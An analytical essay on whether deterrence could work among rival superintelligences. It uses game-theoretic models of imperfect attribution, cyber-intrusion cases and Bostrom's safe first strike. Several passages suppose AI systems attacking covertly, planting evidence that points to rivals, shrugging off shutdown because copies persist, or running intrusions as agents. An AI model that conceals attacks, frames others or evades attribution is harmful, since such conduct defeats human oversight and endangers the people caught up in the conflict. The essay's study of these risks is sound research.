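# Attribution of Covert and Anonymous Attacks as a Condition for Deterrence among Superintelligences

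## What does a threat of retaliation need to know about the attacker?

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act through fear of its consequences. Nuclear powers have relied on it for some seventy years. A government does not launch missiles at a nuclear-armed rival because it expects missiles back. This assumes that the victim will know whom to retaliate against, which was a fair assumption between missile powers but is a poor one for computer intrusions. It may also be a poor one for conflict among superintelligences, where an attacker might hide its role, make the damage look like an accident, or leave evidence that points to someone else.

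A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists, so every claim about deterring one rests on theory or on analogy with states and criminals. Deterrence also needs at least two parties, and there may be only one superintelligence. In a draft on the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which one system shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do. In their model, the leading system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, while the rival prepares a defence. If the attack takes less time to prepare than the defence plus the rival's lag, the leader wins and has no rival left to deter. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single survivor is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time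 of 30, the chance of a single survivor drops to about 0.3 per cent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean provisionally towards the values that leave one survivor. Discussions of deterrence among superintelligences therefore assume, rather than predict, that rivals will last long enough to threaten each other. They also tentatively think that several systems would be safer for humanity than one, provided the systems do not fight persistently, with humans as civilian casualties. Deterrence is one thing that might prevent such fighting.

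### Punishment, denial and the return address

Strategists since Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) have distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling draws a closely related distinction between forcible action, which works against weeds and floods as well as armies, and hurting, which works only on a target that can feel pain or has something to lose. Denial therefore doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is, since a well-defended data centre keeps out whoever tries to get in. To punish an attacker, the defender must identify it and be able to reach something it values. Nobody can say yet what that would be for a superintelligence (its hardware, its copies, its influence,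 the state it serves).

Radar and satellites can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site, which identifies the attacker. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, remarked in 2010 that a missile has a return address, whereas a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a game-theoretic study of the problem, opens with his remark. Before it can punish the right party, the victim of a covert attack must find out whether the harm came from an attack rather than an accident or natural causes, which system carried out the attack, and who ordered it. Answering the first question is called detection, and answering the other two is called attribution.

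Each of these can go wrong separately, and the cyber cases that Baliga and colleagues collect show how:

- The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers, not the victims, eventually found it. Detection had failed.
- In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks while it was preparing for possible action in Iraq. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States went so far as to send a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Investigators had an origin for the traffic and the wrong party behind it.
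- In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. There was no enemy to find.

A victim may also do nothing. In the early 2000s, intruders took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, a breach later named Titan Rain, and the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this restraint to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

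The question of who gave the order deserves more attention than it usually gets, because this is where AI differs most from missiles. A superintelligence may choose an attack itself or carry it out on a state's orders, so a victim that has correctly identified the system still has to decide whether the state wanted the attack, lost control of the system or never had control. A state that did order the attack could deny it. *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, describes a similar excuse, in which a government tests a rival's resolve with a small trespass and, if it meets resistance, pretends that the trespass was inadvertent, and so not an attack, or that it was unauthorized, which admits the act but denies the order.

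### When does the threat work?

Whether punishment deters comes down to a comparison that fits on one line. Let g be what a would-be attacker gains from the attack and c what punishment would cost it. Let h be the chance that punishment hits it if it attacks, and f the chance that punishment hits it if it does not. Attacking is then worth g − h × c on average, and holding back is worth −f × c. Holding back is the better choice when

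(h − f) × c > g

The model of Baliga and colleagues contains the same condition, with c set to 1. An attacker in their model strikes only if its gain exceeds the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. If attribution is perfect and the victim is always willing to retaliate, h is 1 and f is 0, and the condition reduces to the usual requirement that the punishment exceed the gain.

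Under imperfect attribution, h is the product of three factors: the chance that the victim detects the attack, the chance that it then identifies the right culprit, and the chance that it then strikes back. Suppose these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. (The numbers here are invented, and only their relations matter.) Then h is 0.486, so an attacker escapes punishment slightly more than half the time. If punishment means a loss of 10 and the prize is worth 4, the expected loss of 4.86 still deters the attack, provided that innocent parties are in no danger of being punished.

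| Situation (c = 10, g = 4) | h | f | (h − f) × c | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.9, attribution 0.6, retaliation 0.9 | 0.486 | 0 | 4.86 | holds |
| The same, with a one-in-ten risk for the innocent | 0.486 | 0.1 | 3.86 | fails |
| Attribution falls to 0.4 | 0.324 | 0 | 3.24 | fails |
| Attribution perfect, detection only 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 3.6 | fails |
| Attribution rises to 0.7, with the one-in-ten risk | 0.567 | 0.1 | 4.67 | holds |

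Because the factors multiply, a high value for one does not make up for a low value for another. A victim that can identify the culprit behind every attack it detects still fails to deter attackers if it mistakes most sabotage for malfunction.

A slightly heavier punishment can sometimes restore deterrence. In the second row of the table, raising the punishment c from 10 to 10.4 would be enough. But c only multiplies the gap between h and f. Where that gap is zero, no punishment deters the attacker, because it runs the same risk whether or not it attacks. A heavier threat may also lower h, since a victim unsure of the culprit will hesitate longer before destroying a suspect than before imposing sanctions on it.

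### The innocent party's side of the threat

Most talk about deterrence concerns h, the risk that the guilty run. It is less obvious why the condition includes f, and Schelling explains this best. He writes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." A threat is meant to give somebody a choice, and it can't influence that choice if the shot comes either way. In a footnote, Schelling says he sometimes relied on a vague threat of his own anger at home, but it lost its effect on one child when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Between armed rivals, such a threat is worse than useless, because an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

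In the standard economic theory of courts, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) report it, convicting an innocent person damages deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* explains that acquitting the guilty makes crime more rewarding, while convicting the innocent makes honesty less rewarding. Likewise, in the arithmetic above, lowering h by 0.1 reduces the left-hand side by the same amount as raising f by 0.1.

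The law-and-economics scholar Henrik Lando raises a serious objection to this symmetry. He argues that the standard view is wrong about convictions of the wrong person. Someone who decides not to rob a bank can't be convicted of that robbery, because it never happens. The police may still wrongly blame him for another crime, but they might have done that even if he had robbed the bank, so the risk gives him no reason to rob it.

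Lando's point also applies to rival superintelligences, but how far depends on whether punishments add up. Suppose that the one-in-ten risk is blame for other parties' attacks, which falls on a system whether or not it attacks. If punishments add up, this raises the risk of both attacking and holding back by 0.1, so the gap stays at 0.486 and deterrence holds. If a system can be destroyed only once, and the two risks are independent, the chance of punishment after attacking is about 0.537. The gap narrows to 0.437, but the added expected loss from attacking is 4.37, which still exceeds the gain of 4. In this second case, deterrence fails only when the risk of mistaken blame exceeds roughly 18 per cent.

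False accusations take two forms, which affect deterrence differently. A false alarm, in which the victim mistakes an accident for an attack and punishes a party that did nothing, reduces the gap by its full probability. Baliga and colleagues likewise subtract the chance of retaliation when nobody attacked, and they note that an attacker cannot affect the chance of wrongly suffering for someone else's strike. Wrongly blaming a party for a rival's real attack does less harm to that party's incentives, at least until such blame becomes common. But it weakens deterrence by lowering h, because the true attacker may escape each time the victim punishes the wrong party. Analyzing cases where several suspects can hide behind one another requires a fuller game model. For AI systems, false alarms may be the larger worry, because complex machinery fails often and for obscure reasons.

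### Bostrom's safe first strike

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which deterrence by punishment no longer works. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless states acquire far stronger powers of policing and global governance. He calls one form of this vulnerability "safe first strike", in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so.

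Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and nuclear weapons were so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a much larger area. Neither side could then have counted on a second strike, meaning retaliation by whatever forces survived the first. If launches had also been very hard to detect, neither side could have fired on warning. Whoever struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, or might at least have believed so, and mutual fear could easily have started a war. Bostrom suggests that biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence might one day create the same situation.

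In Bostrom's scenario, the strike is "safe" because the victim has nothing left to strike back with. Launches that are hard to detect matter because the victim cannot fire before the missiles land. There are two superpowers, and the victim knows who attacked it. Bostrom does not say that "safe" means anonymous, and his scenario does not depend on anonymity.

In terms of the condition, Bostrom's attacker reduces the chance of retaliation to zero, and an anonymous attacker reduces the chance of attribution to zero. Either is enough to bring h to zero, but the remedies differ. Submarines that survive a first strike restore the ability to retaliate in Bostrom's case, but they don't help a victim whose arsenal is intact and who doesn't know who attacked.

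In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) examine whether advanced AI could bring about the disarming version. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because the weapons are technologically primitive and not networked, and because physics limits how far the noise of a submarine's engine carries through churning seawater. They expect threatened states to respond with measures such as "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Such a system would protect the retaliation factor but somewhat worsen the others. It can misfire, which raises f, and it needs a target chosen in advance, which an anonymous attacker does not provide.

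Identifying the attacker is not always enough for deterrence. Bostrom points to actors who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, and argues that against a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every one of them were certain to get caught. For such an actor g exceeds c, so even perfect forensics would not deter it.

### Two opposed expectations

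For attackers who can be deterred, the outlook depends on how technology changes h and f, and there are two conflicting expectations about this. One is that better forensics will expose attackers, as American officials have suggested for years. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. The Defense Department's 2015 cyber strategy, which Baliga and colleagues quote, describes investments that "reduce the anonymity of state and non-state actor activity in cyberspace". A superintelligent investigator would presumably identify attackers better than any human agency, pushing h towards 1 and f towards 0.

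The other expectation is that better concealment will protect attackers. A system that can reconstruct an intrusion from faint traces might also be able to attack without leaving any, or to leave traces that point to a rival. Then h would fall, and f might rise as victims began to suspect sabotage in ordinary breakdowns.

In his paper, Bostrom sees a strong trend towards states being able to monitor what people do in physical space, and a less certain one online, where encryption and anonymization tools have spread. He adds that strong enough physical surveillance would also expose online activity, since a camera can record what someone types before it is encrypted. These points concern a state's surveillance of its own population. He is much less confident that surveillance would help against rival powers, and thinks it about as likely to make conflict between them worse. A superintelligence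 investigating a rival would be in that harder position, because it would be looking for evidence on machines the rival controls.

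## What happens to deterrence when the attacker can only be guessed?

An investigation into a covert attack usually ends with a suspect and a degree of confidence, and the victim has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The condition (h − f) × c > g treats h and f, the risks of punishment for the guilty and the innocent, as fixed numbers, but both depend on whom the victim is willing to punish. That depends on whom it believes guilty, which depends in turn on how often it expects each suspect to attack. Baliga and colleagues built their model to find the equilibrium of this circular relationship between attacks and punishment. The model is a purely theoretical account of governments and hackers, and the paper uses real intrusions to illustrate it, not to test it.

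### The victim's decision

One of several potential attackers, or none, gets an opportunity to strike. Only that attacker knows what it would gain, and it chooses whether to attack. The victim then sees a signal, which includes anything an investigation might find, such as which systems the intruder targeted, where the servers were and what the malicious code looks like. The signal may also be that nothing seems wrong. Everybody knows how likely each signal is after an attack by each suspect and after no attack. Finally, the victim chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

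The victim wants to hit the guilty and spare the innocent. Let B be its benefit from punishing a party that attacked, C its cost from punishing one that didn't, and p the probability, given the signal, that a particular suspect is guilty. Retaliation is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. The victim therefore prefers to strike back when

p > p* = C / (B + C)

This p* is the retaliation threshold. If a wrongful strike costs as much as a rightful one brings in, the threshold is one half. If it costs three times as much, the threshold is 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. (Baliga and colleagues fix B + C at 1, so their threshold is simply 1 − B.)

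The formula leaves out the damage from the attack itself, because the victim has suffered that damage whether or not it retaliates. A severe attack lowers the threshold only if it raises B or lowers C. B may come from disrupting an attack still under way, from a reputation for hitting back, or from revenge. Baliga and colleagues assume that B is never negative. That assumption sets aside the older worry in nuclear strategy that a victim who knows who attacked may still prefer not to fight.

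### How one suspect shelters another

Suppose there are two suspects, Alpha and Beta, and a victim with a threshold of 0.75. The victim detects every attack and has no false alarms, and its evidence points to the right suspect 80 per cent of the time. Each suspect attacks in one month out of ten, never in the same month as the other. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

Over 1,000 months, Beta attacks 100 times, and the evidence points to Beta after 80 of those attacks. Alpha also attacks 100 times, and the evidence wrongly points to Beta after 20 of them. Beta is therefore guilty in 80 of the 100 cases where the evidence points to it. That is above the threshold, so the victim punishes Beta.

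If Alpha now attacks in three months out of ten while Beta attacks as often as before, Alpha's 300 attacks leave evidence against Beta 60 times. Beta is then guilty in only 80 of the 140 cases where the evidence points to it, or 57 per cent, so the victim does not retaliate. Beta can attack safely, although it has done nothing to hide and the forensics have not changed.

With evidence of this quality, the victim will punish Beta only if Beta attacks at least three-quarters as often as Alpha. A rise in Alpha's rate from 0.1 to 0.14, rather than to 0.3, would have been enough to stop the victim from punishing Beta. With Alpha's rate at 0.3, the victim would punish Beta only if the evidence were right at least 90 per cent of the time.

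Beta has no reason not to use this opening, but the more often it attacks, the more convincing the evidence against it becomes. If it has enough targets worth attacking, its attack rate rises to 0.225, where evidence against it again means a 75 per cent chance of guilt. The victim is then indifferent between retaliating and not, and retaliates just often enough to keep Beta from attacking more often.

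| Alpha's attack rate | Beta's attack rate | Chance that Beta is guilty when the evidence points to it | Chance that Alpha is guilty when the evidence points to it | Whom the victim punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | whichever the evidence points to |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 57% | 92% | only Alpha |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 75% | 84% | Alpha always, Beta sometimes |

Attacks on the victim rise from 0.2 to 0.525 a month. Alpha's change in behaviour accounts for 0.2 of the increase, and Beta accounts for the other 0.125.

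In their central result, Baliga and colleagues prove the general version for any number of attackers. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacks at least as often as before. The attackers don't need to coordinate, and in the model none of them gains or loses directly from the others' actions. They are linked only through their shared victim, who can't blame one of them more without blaming the rest less.

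Each attacker encourages the others, but this does not escalate until everyone attacks all the time. There is only one stable outcome, because suspicion depends on how the suspects compare. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would gain any cover, and they would lose a little because a smaller share of the alarms would be false. Some economic models of crime waves, by contrast, have more than one stable outcome because criminals can swamp the police. The comparison between suspects also makes their behavior more alike. If the victim assumed that every attack came from Alpha, even a fairly peaceable Beta could attack with impunity, so a mild suspect behaves more like an aggressive one than its own preferences would suggest.

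The 2018 US National Defense Strategy proposed to concentrate on China and Russia, an example of watching the worst offenders. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky objects that automatically retaliating against those two after every cyberattack would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. In the model, an attacker who can imitate others tends to imitate those who are already aggressive and easy to identify, because victims most readily believe evidence against such suspects.

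It is hard to say how much of this happens in practice. Baliga and colleagues point to American reluctance to retaliate for intrusions that investigators traced to China. That reluctance is consistent with a fear that someone else was responsible and was relying on China's reputation to draw the blame, but also with ordinary caution towards a nuclear power.

### When better evidence brings more attacks

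If uncertain blame weakens deterrence, better forensics ought to strengthen it. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements do and others can backfire.

In one of their worked examples, Iran is the victim, with a threshold of 0.75, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. In each period Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither gets an opportunity to attack, with equal odds. At the start, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is always right and evidence against Israel is right about 76 per cent of the time, so Iran acts on both. This deters the less tempting attacks, so Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half.

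Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia becomes ambiguous and Iran stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which pushes the evidence against Israel below the threshold for retaliation too. Iran no longer retaliates against either country, and both attack at every opportunity. Attacks rise from 43 to 67 per cent of periods, even though Iran's detection has improved.

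Here the extra detection came with worse attribution, so the result is perhaps not very surprising. The other example is more surprising because the evidence only improves. The United States has one suspect, North Korea, and a threshold of one half. An alarm goes off after three-quarters of attacks, and also in a quarter of quiet periods. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. They could ignore the snippet and be as well informed as before. But once they know of it, an alarm without the snippet looks more like a false alarm. An alarm used to be three times as likely after an attack as in a quiet period, but an alarm without the snippet is only twice as likely.

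The United States therefore retaliates after a third of these weaker alarms, whereas it used to retaliate after two-thirds of all alarms. North Korea's attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent. In terms of the earlier condition, h falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, and f falls from about 0.17 to 0.08. The United States makes fewer false accusations but suffers more attacks, so if attacks do enough harm, it was better off without the snippet.

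Baliga explained in an interview with Kellogg Insight that a victim with better attribution tools will respond more harshly to some signals and more leniently to others, so its average response can become either harsher or more lenient.

| Change in the victim's evidence | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | never increase |
| More detection, with a clear culprit for each newly detected attack | never increase |
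| More detection, with attribution exactly as good as before | never increase |
| Attacks too murky to justify punishing the true attacker go unnoticed instead | never increase |
| More detection, but the newly detected attacks look like another suspect's work | may increase |
| Evidence already strong enough for retaliation splits into stronger and weaker kinds | may increase |

In the fourth row, the victim gains from missing attacks, which seems perverse. Baliga and colleagues explain this with the example of teenagers whose 1998 intrusion led American investigators to suspect Iraq. If such intrusions make the United States unwilling to act on evidence of real Iraqi attacks, it would do better not to detect them. It wasn't going to punish the teenagers anyway, and evidence pointing to Iraq would be more reliable without their intrusions.

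All of this assumes that attackers know how good the victim's evidence is. A victim that improves its forensics in secret can only gain, because its retaliation becomes more accurate and attackers don't change their behavior. Baliga and colleagues think it unrealistic that attackers would notice nothing, and they expect the same effects when attackers have only a rough idea of how good the evidence is.

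### Deciding before the attack

So far the victim has chosen its response after the attack, when it is too late to prevent it. It might do better by committing to a response in advance. Armed forces do something like this when they issue a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or when they let a commander retaliate without asking civilian leaders first. Baliga and colleagues show that under the best advance commitment, every attacker attacks less often than it would without one, or equally often. This commitment involves harsher retaliation after some signals and, less obviously, can involve milder retaliation after others.

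In their example, a single suspect gets an opportunity to attack in half of all periods. An attack gains it either 0.25 or 1, with equal probability, and it loses 1 if punished. The victim may see nothing, a weak signal or a strong signal. The strong signal follows half of attacks and a sixth of periods without an attack. The weak signal follows a third of each, so it carries no information about whether an attack occurred.

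Without commitment, the victim retaliates half the time after either signal. An attack then adds only 1/6 to the suspect's probability of being punished, which is too little to deter attacks even for the smaller gain, so the suspect attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, the victim ignores the weak signal and retaliates three times out of four after the strong one. An attack then adds 1/4 to the probability of punishment, just enough to deter attacks for the smaller gain, and attacks fall from half of all periods to a quarter.

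Retaliation after the weak signal was useless from the start, because it raised h and f equally. It also becomes harder to justify as deterrence improves. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms is false, and the chance that a weak signal reflects a real attack drops from a half to a quarter. Baliga and colleagues therefore advise being harsher after the clearest evidence. They are also sceptical of a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, because the location of a server is weak evidence. In an essay for a policy audience, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues accept that some attacks will go undeterred and unpunished.

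A defender gains most by directing extra threats at the suspects whose behaviour they will change, either because those suspects' attacks are easy to trace or because they have a lot to lose. These are not necessarily the most aggressive suspects, because an extra threat won't deter a system that would attack under any threat.

Commitment also matters for the choice of weapon. In the model, giving the victim a more destructive weapon never increases attacks, as long as the victim keeps the old one for cases where it is less sure who attacked. A milder weapon sometimes leads to more attacks, because an unsure victim will be tempted to use it where it would otherwise have struck hard. In that case, promising never to use the milder weapon could help. Baliga and colleagues concede that their model leaves out other dangers of heavy retaliation, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons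 seem normal.

### Bluffing about the power to retaliate

Potential attackers in this model know how much retaliation would hurt. That assumption is doubtful for cyber weapons, and probably for whatever superintelligences would use. Cyber weapons often exploit software flaws that the other side hasn't found, so demonstrating one gives the other side a chance to repair the flaw. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory*, add that retaliation may use up the weapon. A victim can still claim to be powerful, but the claim alone is poor evidence because weak victims can make it too.

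In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) ask whether a victim can deter an attack by making unverifiable claims about its capability to retaliate. Their model has one suspect and one victim, whose capability is either high or low. The victim announces "high" or "low" and faces no direct penalty for lying. The suspect then decides whether to attack. The victim gets an imperfect indication of whether an attack took place and decides whether to retaliate. As before, it retaliates if the probability that the suspect attacked is above w / (r + w), where r is the reward for a correct strike and w is the penalty for a mistaken one. A highly capable victim gets a larger reward from a correct strike, so it needs less evidence to retaliate.

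*Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, a 2019 working paper, contains the proofs and two numerical cases. Deterrence in this game is never complete. If the suspect never attacked, every alarm would be false and the victim would never retaliate, so the suspect could attack without being punished. The argument depends on the victim deciding whether to retaliate only after an alarm, and it would also apply to a superintelligent victim with imperfect evidence and no way to commit itself in advance.

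The victim's announcements also can't always be truthful. If the suspect believed them, one type of victim, strong or weak, would gain by lying, so the suspect would have no reason to keep believing them. A partial bluff can survive, in which the strong victim always announces "high" and the weak one does so some of the time. In one of the numerical cases, this lowers the probability of attack to 0.715, from 0.772 when announcements carry no information. The victim's average loss falls from 0.36 to 0.298, on a scale where an unavenged attack counts as a loss of 1.

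Surprisingly, this improvement comes from the victim announcing "low". By the paper's formulas, the suspect attacks with a probability of about 0.87 after hearing "high" and 0.41 after hearing "low". A claim of strength attracts attacks because the victim then retaliates whatever the evidence shows. The suspect expects punishment whether or not it attacks, which is the threat without assurance that Schelling warned against. After announcing "low", the victim retaliates only when its evidence suggests an attack, so the suspect can gain from restraint.

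In the other case, announcements raise the probability of attack from 0.260 to 0.729, yet the victim's loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". Victims do better because more frequent attacks mean fewer mistaken retaliations, and because the extra attacks fall mostly on victims strong enough to profit from hitting back. Welburn and colleagues suggest that governments should ask whether deterrence is the right goal.

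That conclusion depends on generous payoffs, since a correct retaliation makes up for between 65 and 90 per cent of the harm in these two cases. On the same figures, the victim would lose even less, about 0.24, if the suspect attacked every time and the victim always retaliated. Few people would accept this as advice about attacks on a power grid, let alone about an attack meant to disempower the victim permanently. Each case also compares one possible equilibrium with another, and Welburn and colleagues leave open how the players would reach either.

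A victim whose statements are not credible might do better by committing in advance to a rule for what it reveals. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) analyse a defender who commits to such a rule before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule links the defender's level of resolve to visible, burdensome actions, such as a higher state of alert. Without the rule, the action must be burdensome enough that an irresolute defender would not copy it. With the rule, a small burden is enough, because the meaning of each action is already settled. They mention laws and automated algorithms as ways to bind a state, and cite evidence that people regard automated systems as a commitment device.

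Their model concerns the will to fight, and the challenger's identity is never in doubt. Still, it suggests one way machines could differ from governments. A superintelligence might let rivals inspect its rule for retaliating, or for disclosing what it can do. This would help only if the rivals could check that the superintelligence actually ran the rule it showed them and couldn't secretly replace it later. Nobody has shown that either is possible.

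### Which assumptions would hold among superintelligences?

The sheltering effect requires only that the victim updates its beliefs sensibly and is reluctant to punish the innocent, and that attackers can work out what the victim will believe. Better reasoning on both sides makes these conditions more likely to hold. A human government that was only 57 per cent confident of Beta's guilt might still punish it out of anger, and Beta would have to allow for that. If a superintelligent victim kept strictly to its threshold for punishment, Beta could calculate how much suspicion it could attract without being punished. If anything, then, the central result should apply better to superintelligences than to states.

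A rational attacker may not care about punishment, though. A superintelligence could calculate perfectly and still be indifferent to its own shutdown if copies elsewhere continued its work. Better evidence of who attacked would then not deter it, just as it would not deter Bostrom's self-sacrificing destroyers.

The assumption that the victim survives is harder to defend. After Bostrom's safe first strike, the victim has no decision to make, and an attack that only cripples it may change its threshold. Suppose a victim with a threshold of 0.75 gets most of its benefit B from stopping the attack in progress and discouraging the next one. If the attack is over before the victim notices it, and there will be no next one, B might fall to a third of its original value. With C unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.9. The victim would thus need stronger evidence to respond to a decisive attack than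 to a routine intrusion, even though a decisive attack leaves it least able to gather evidence.

Baliga and colleagues also assume that the victim has a list of suspects, which it may not, and that no attacker cares whether another suffers retaliation. The second assumption is false among rivals for dominance. If the victim wrongly punishes Alpha for Beta's attack, Beta escapes punishment and weakens a competitor. Baliga makes this point about states in the Kellogg Insight interview, where he says that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. An attacker with such motives may strike even when it gains nothing directly, so the model probably understates the danger.

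The most doubtful assumption is that everyone agrees on how good the evidence is. In the example's opening position, both suspects attack at a rate of 0.1 and the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. If Beta believes the evidence is right only 60 per cent of the time, it concludes that evidence against it will never reach the threshold of 0.75. It therefore attacks, expecting no retaliation, but the victim is 80 per cent sure that Beta did it and retaliates. Beta would have been deterred if it had known how good the evidence was. If Beta instead overestimated the evidence, a victim whose forensics were too poor to reach the threshold could still deter it.

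States can judge each other's forensics from decades of intrusions. Superintelligences might change too fast for such a record to build up, and each would have reason to hide what it can trace, since a rival who knows the method can try to evade it. Announcing the figure wouldn't help much. A victim with poor forensics would gain from claiming good ones, just as a weak victim gains from claiming strength in Welburn and colleagues' model, so its rivals would discount the claim. The victim's own estimates would also be unreliable. The 57 per cent in the example came from knowing how often Alpha and Beta attack, and no such rates would exist before the first attack between superintelligences.

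## How reliably are cyber intrusions traced, now that AI agents carry some of them out?

The examples in the previous section assumed that the victim's evidence was right 80 per cent of the time. We can't estimate the real figure from past cyber intrusions, because most of those that investigators couldn't trace are missing from the record. Investigators have been tracing intrusions to foreign governments since the late 1990s. They often name a culprit, and some of their work is very good. Since 2025, however, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) have run intrusions in which the usual clues about the people responsible are harder to find.

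### From a log file to a government

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, drew on company reports and interviews with analysts to describe how investigators identify who was behind an intrusion. They treat attribution as a matter of degree and describe investigators working on several levels at once. Technical analysts study how the intruder got in and what it did. Others combine those findings with outside information to form competing hypotheses about what kind of operation it was. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. Conclusions become less certain at each level, because investigators can establish from a log file how an intruder entered a network, but rarely why.

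The first section distinguished the system that carries out an attack from whoever ordered it. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* adds the person at the keyboard, whom investigators have to identify separately.

Much of the technical evidence comes from attackers reusing servers and code to save work, which lets investigators link one operation to another. Code that many criminals use is little help, but researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of the Stuxnet worm also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that few people had.

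Attackers' habits also provide clues. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the hackers' servers were ready to receive instructions during office hours in Shanghai and inactive at lunchtime, at night and at weekends. The security company CrowdStrike blamed a different campaign on Russians partly because the attackers had packaged most of their software during the Russian working day. The researchers who discovered the Careto spyware found Spanish slang in it that they thought a foreigner would be unlikely to know. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake, but investigators use them to support conclusions they have reached by other means.

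An attack may also require knowledge or equipment that few parties have. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz plant and probably centrifuges of the same model to test the worm on. These requirements ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

The best evidence often comes from outside the compromised network. In the Moonlight Maze intrusions, discovered in 1998, spies took material from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed investigators to blame the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigator can draw on its "aperture", and they think it explains why capable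 intelligence agencies can attribute intrusions that even very good companies can't.

A company can sometimes trace intrusions to a specific organization with the help of public material, though. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher started from an online nickname, "cpyy", that had appeared in several breaches. Registration data tied it to a real name. The man's photo albums included a folder called "office", and the researcher used details in those pictures to identify a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

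Considering motive narrows the list of suspects further, but it also exposes the investigation to prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few Saudi Shia activists had carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered it even if no evidence supported this.

According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of attribution depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have, and the attacker's skill. In the cases they examined, the most convincing published evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or failure to consider forensics. The man who ran the drug market Silk Road had advertised it under a username that he had earlier used alongside his real email address. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to switch on the software that hid his location. Rid and Buchanan find this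 reassuring because people reliably make mistakes and one is enough to expose an intruder. It is unclear whether AI agents would make mistakes as reliably.

### How often and how fast do victims name someone?

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, records politically relevant cyber operations from public sources. According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, the vast majority of these incidents are eventually attributed, most within four months of the start of the operation, though some take 50 months or more. The tracker defines attribution broadly, counting company reports, leaks, official statements, indictments and attackers' own claims of responsibility.

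*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) uses the same database but reports that most incidents go unattributed. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. They probably differ partly because the report covers attacks on EU members in a single recent year, some of which investigators had barely had time to solve. Even for ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, a named group was behind only 23 of the 41 attacks counted. Those groups usually name themselves because publicity helps them extort money, and they seldom say which country they work from.

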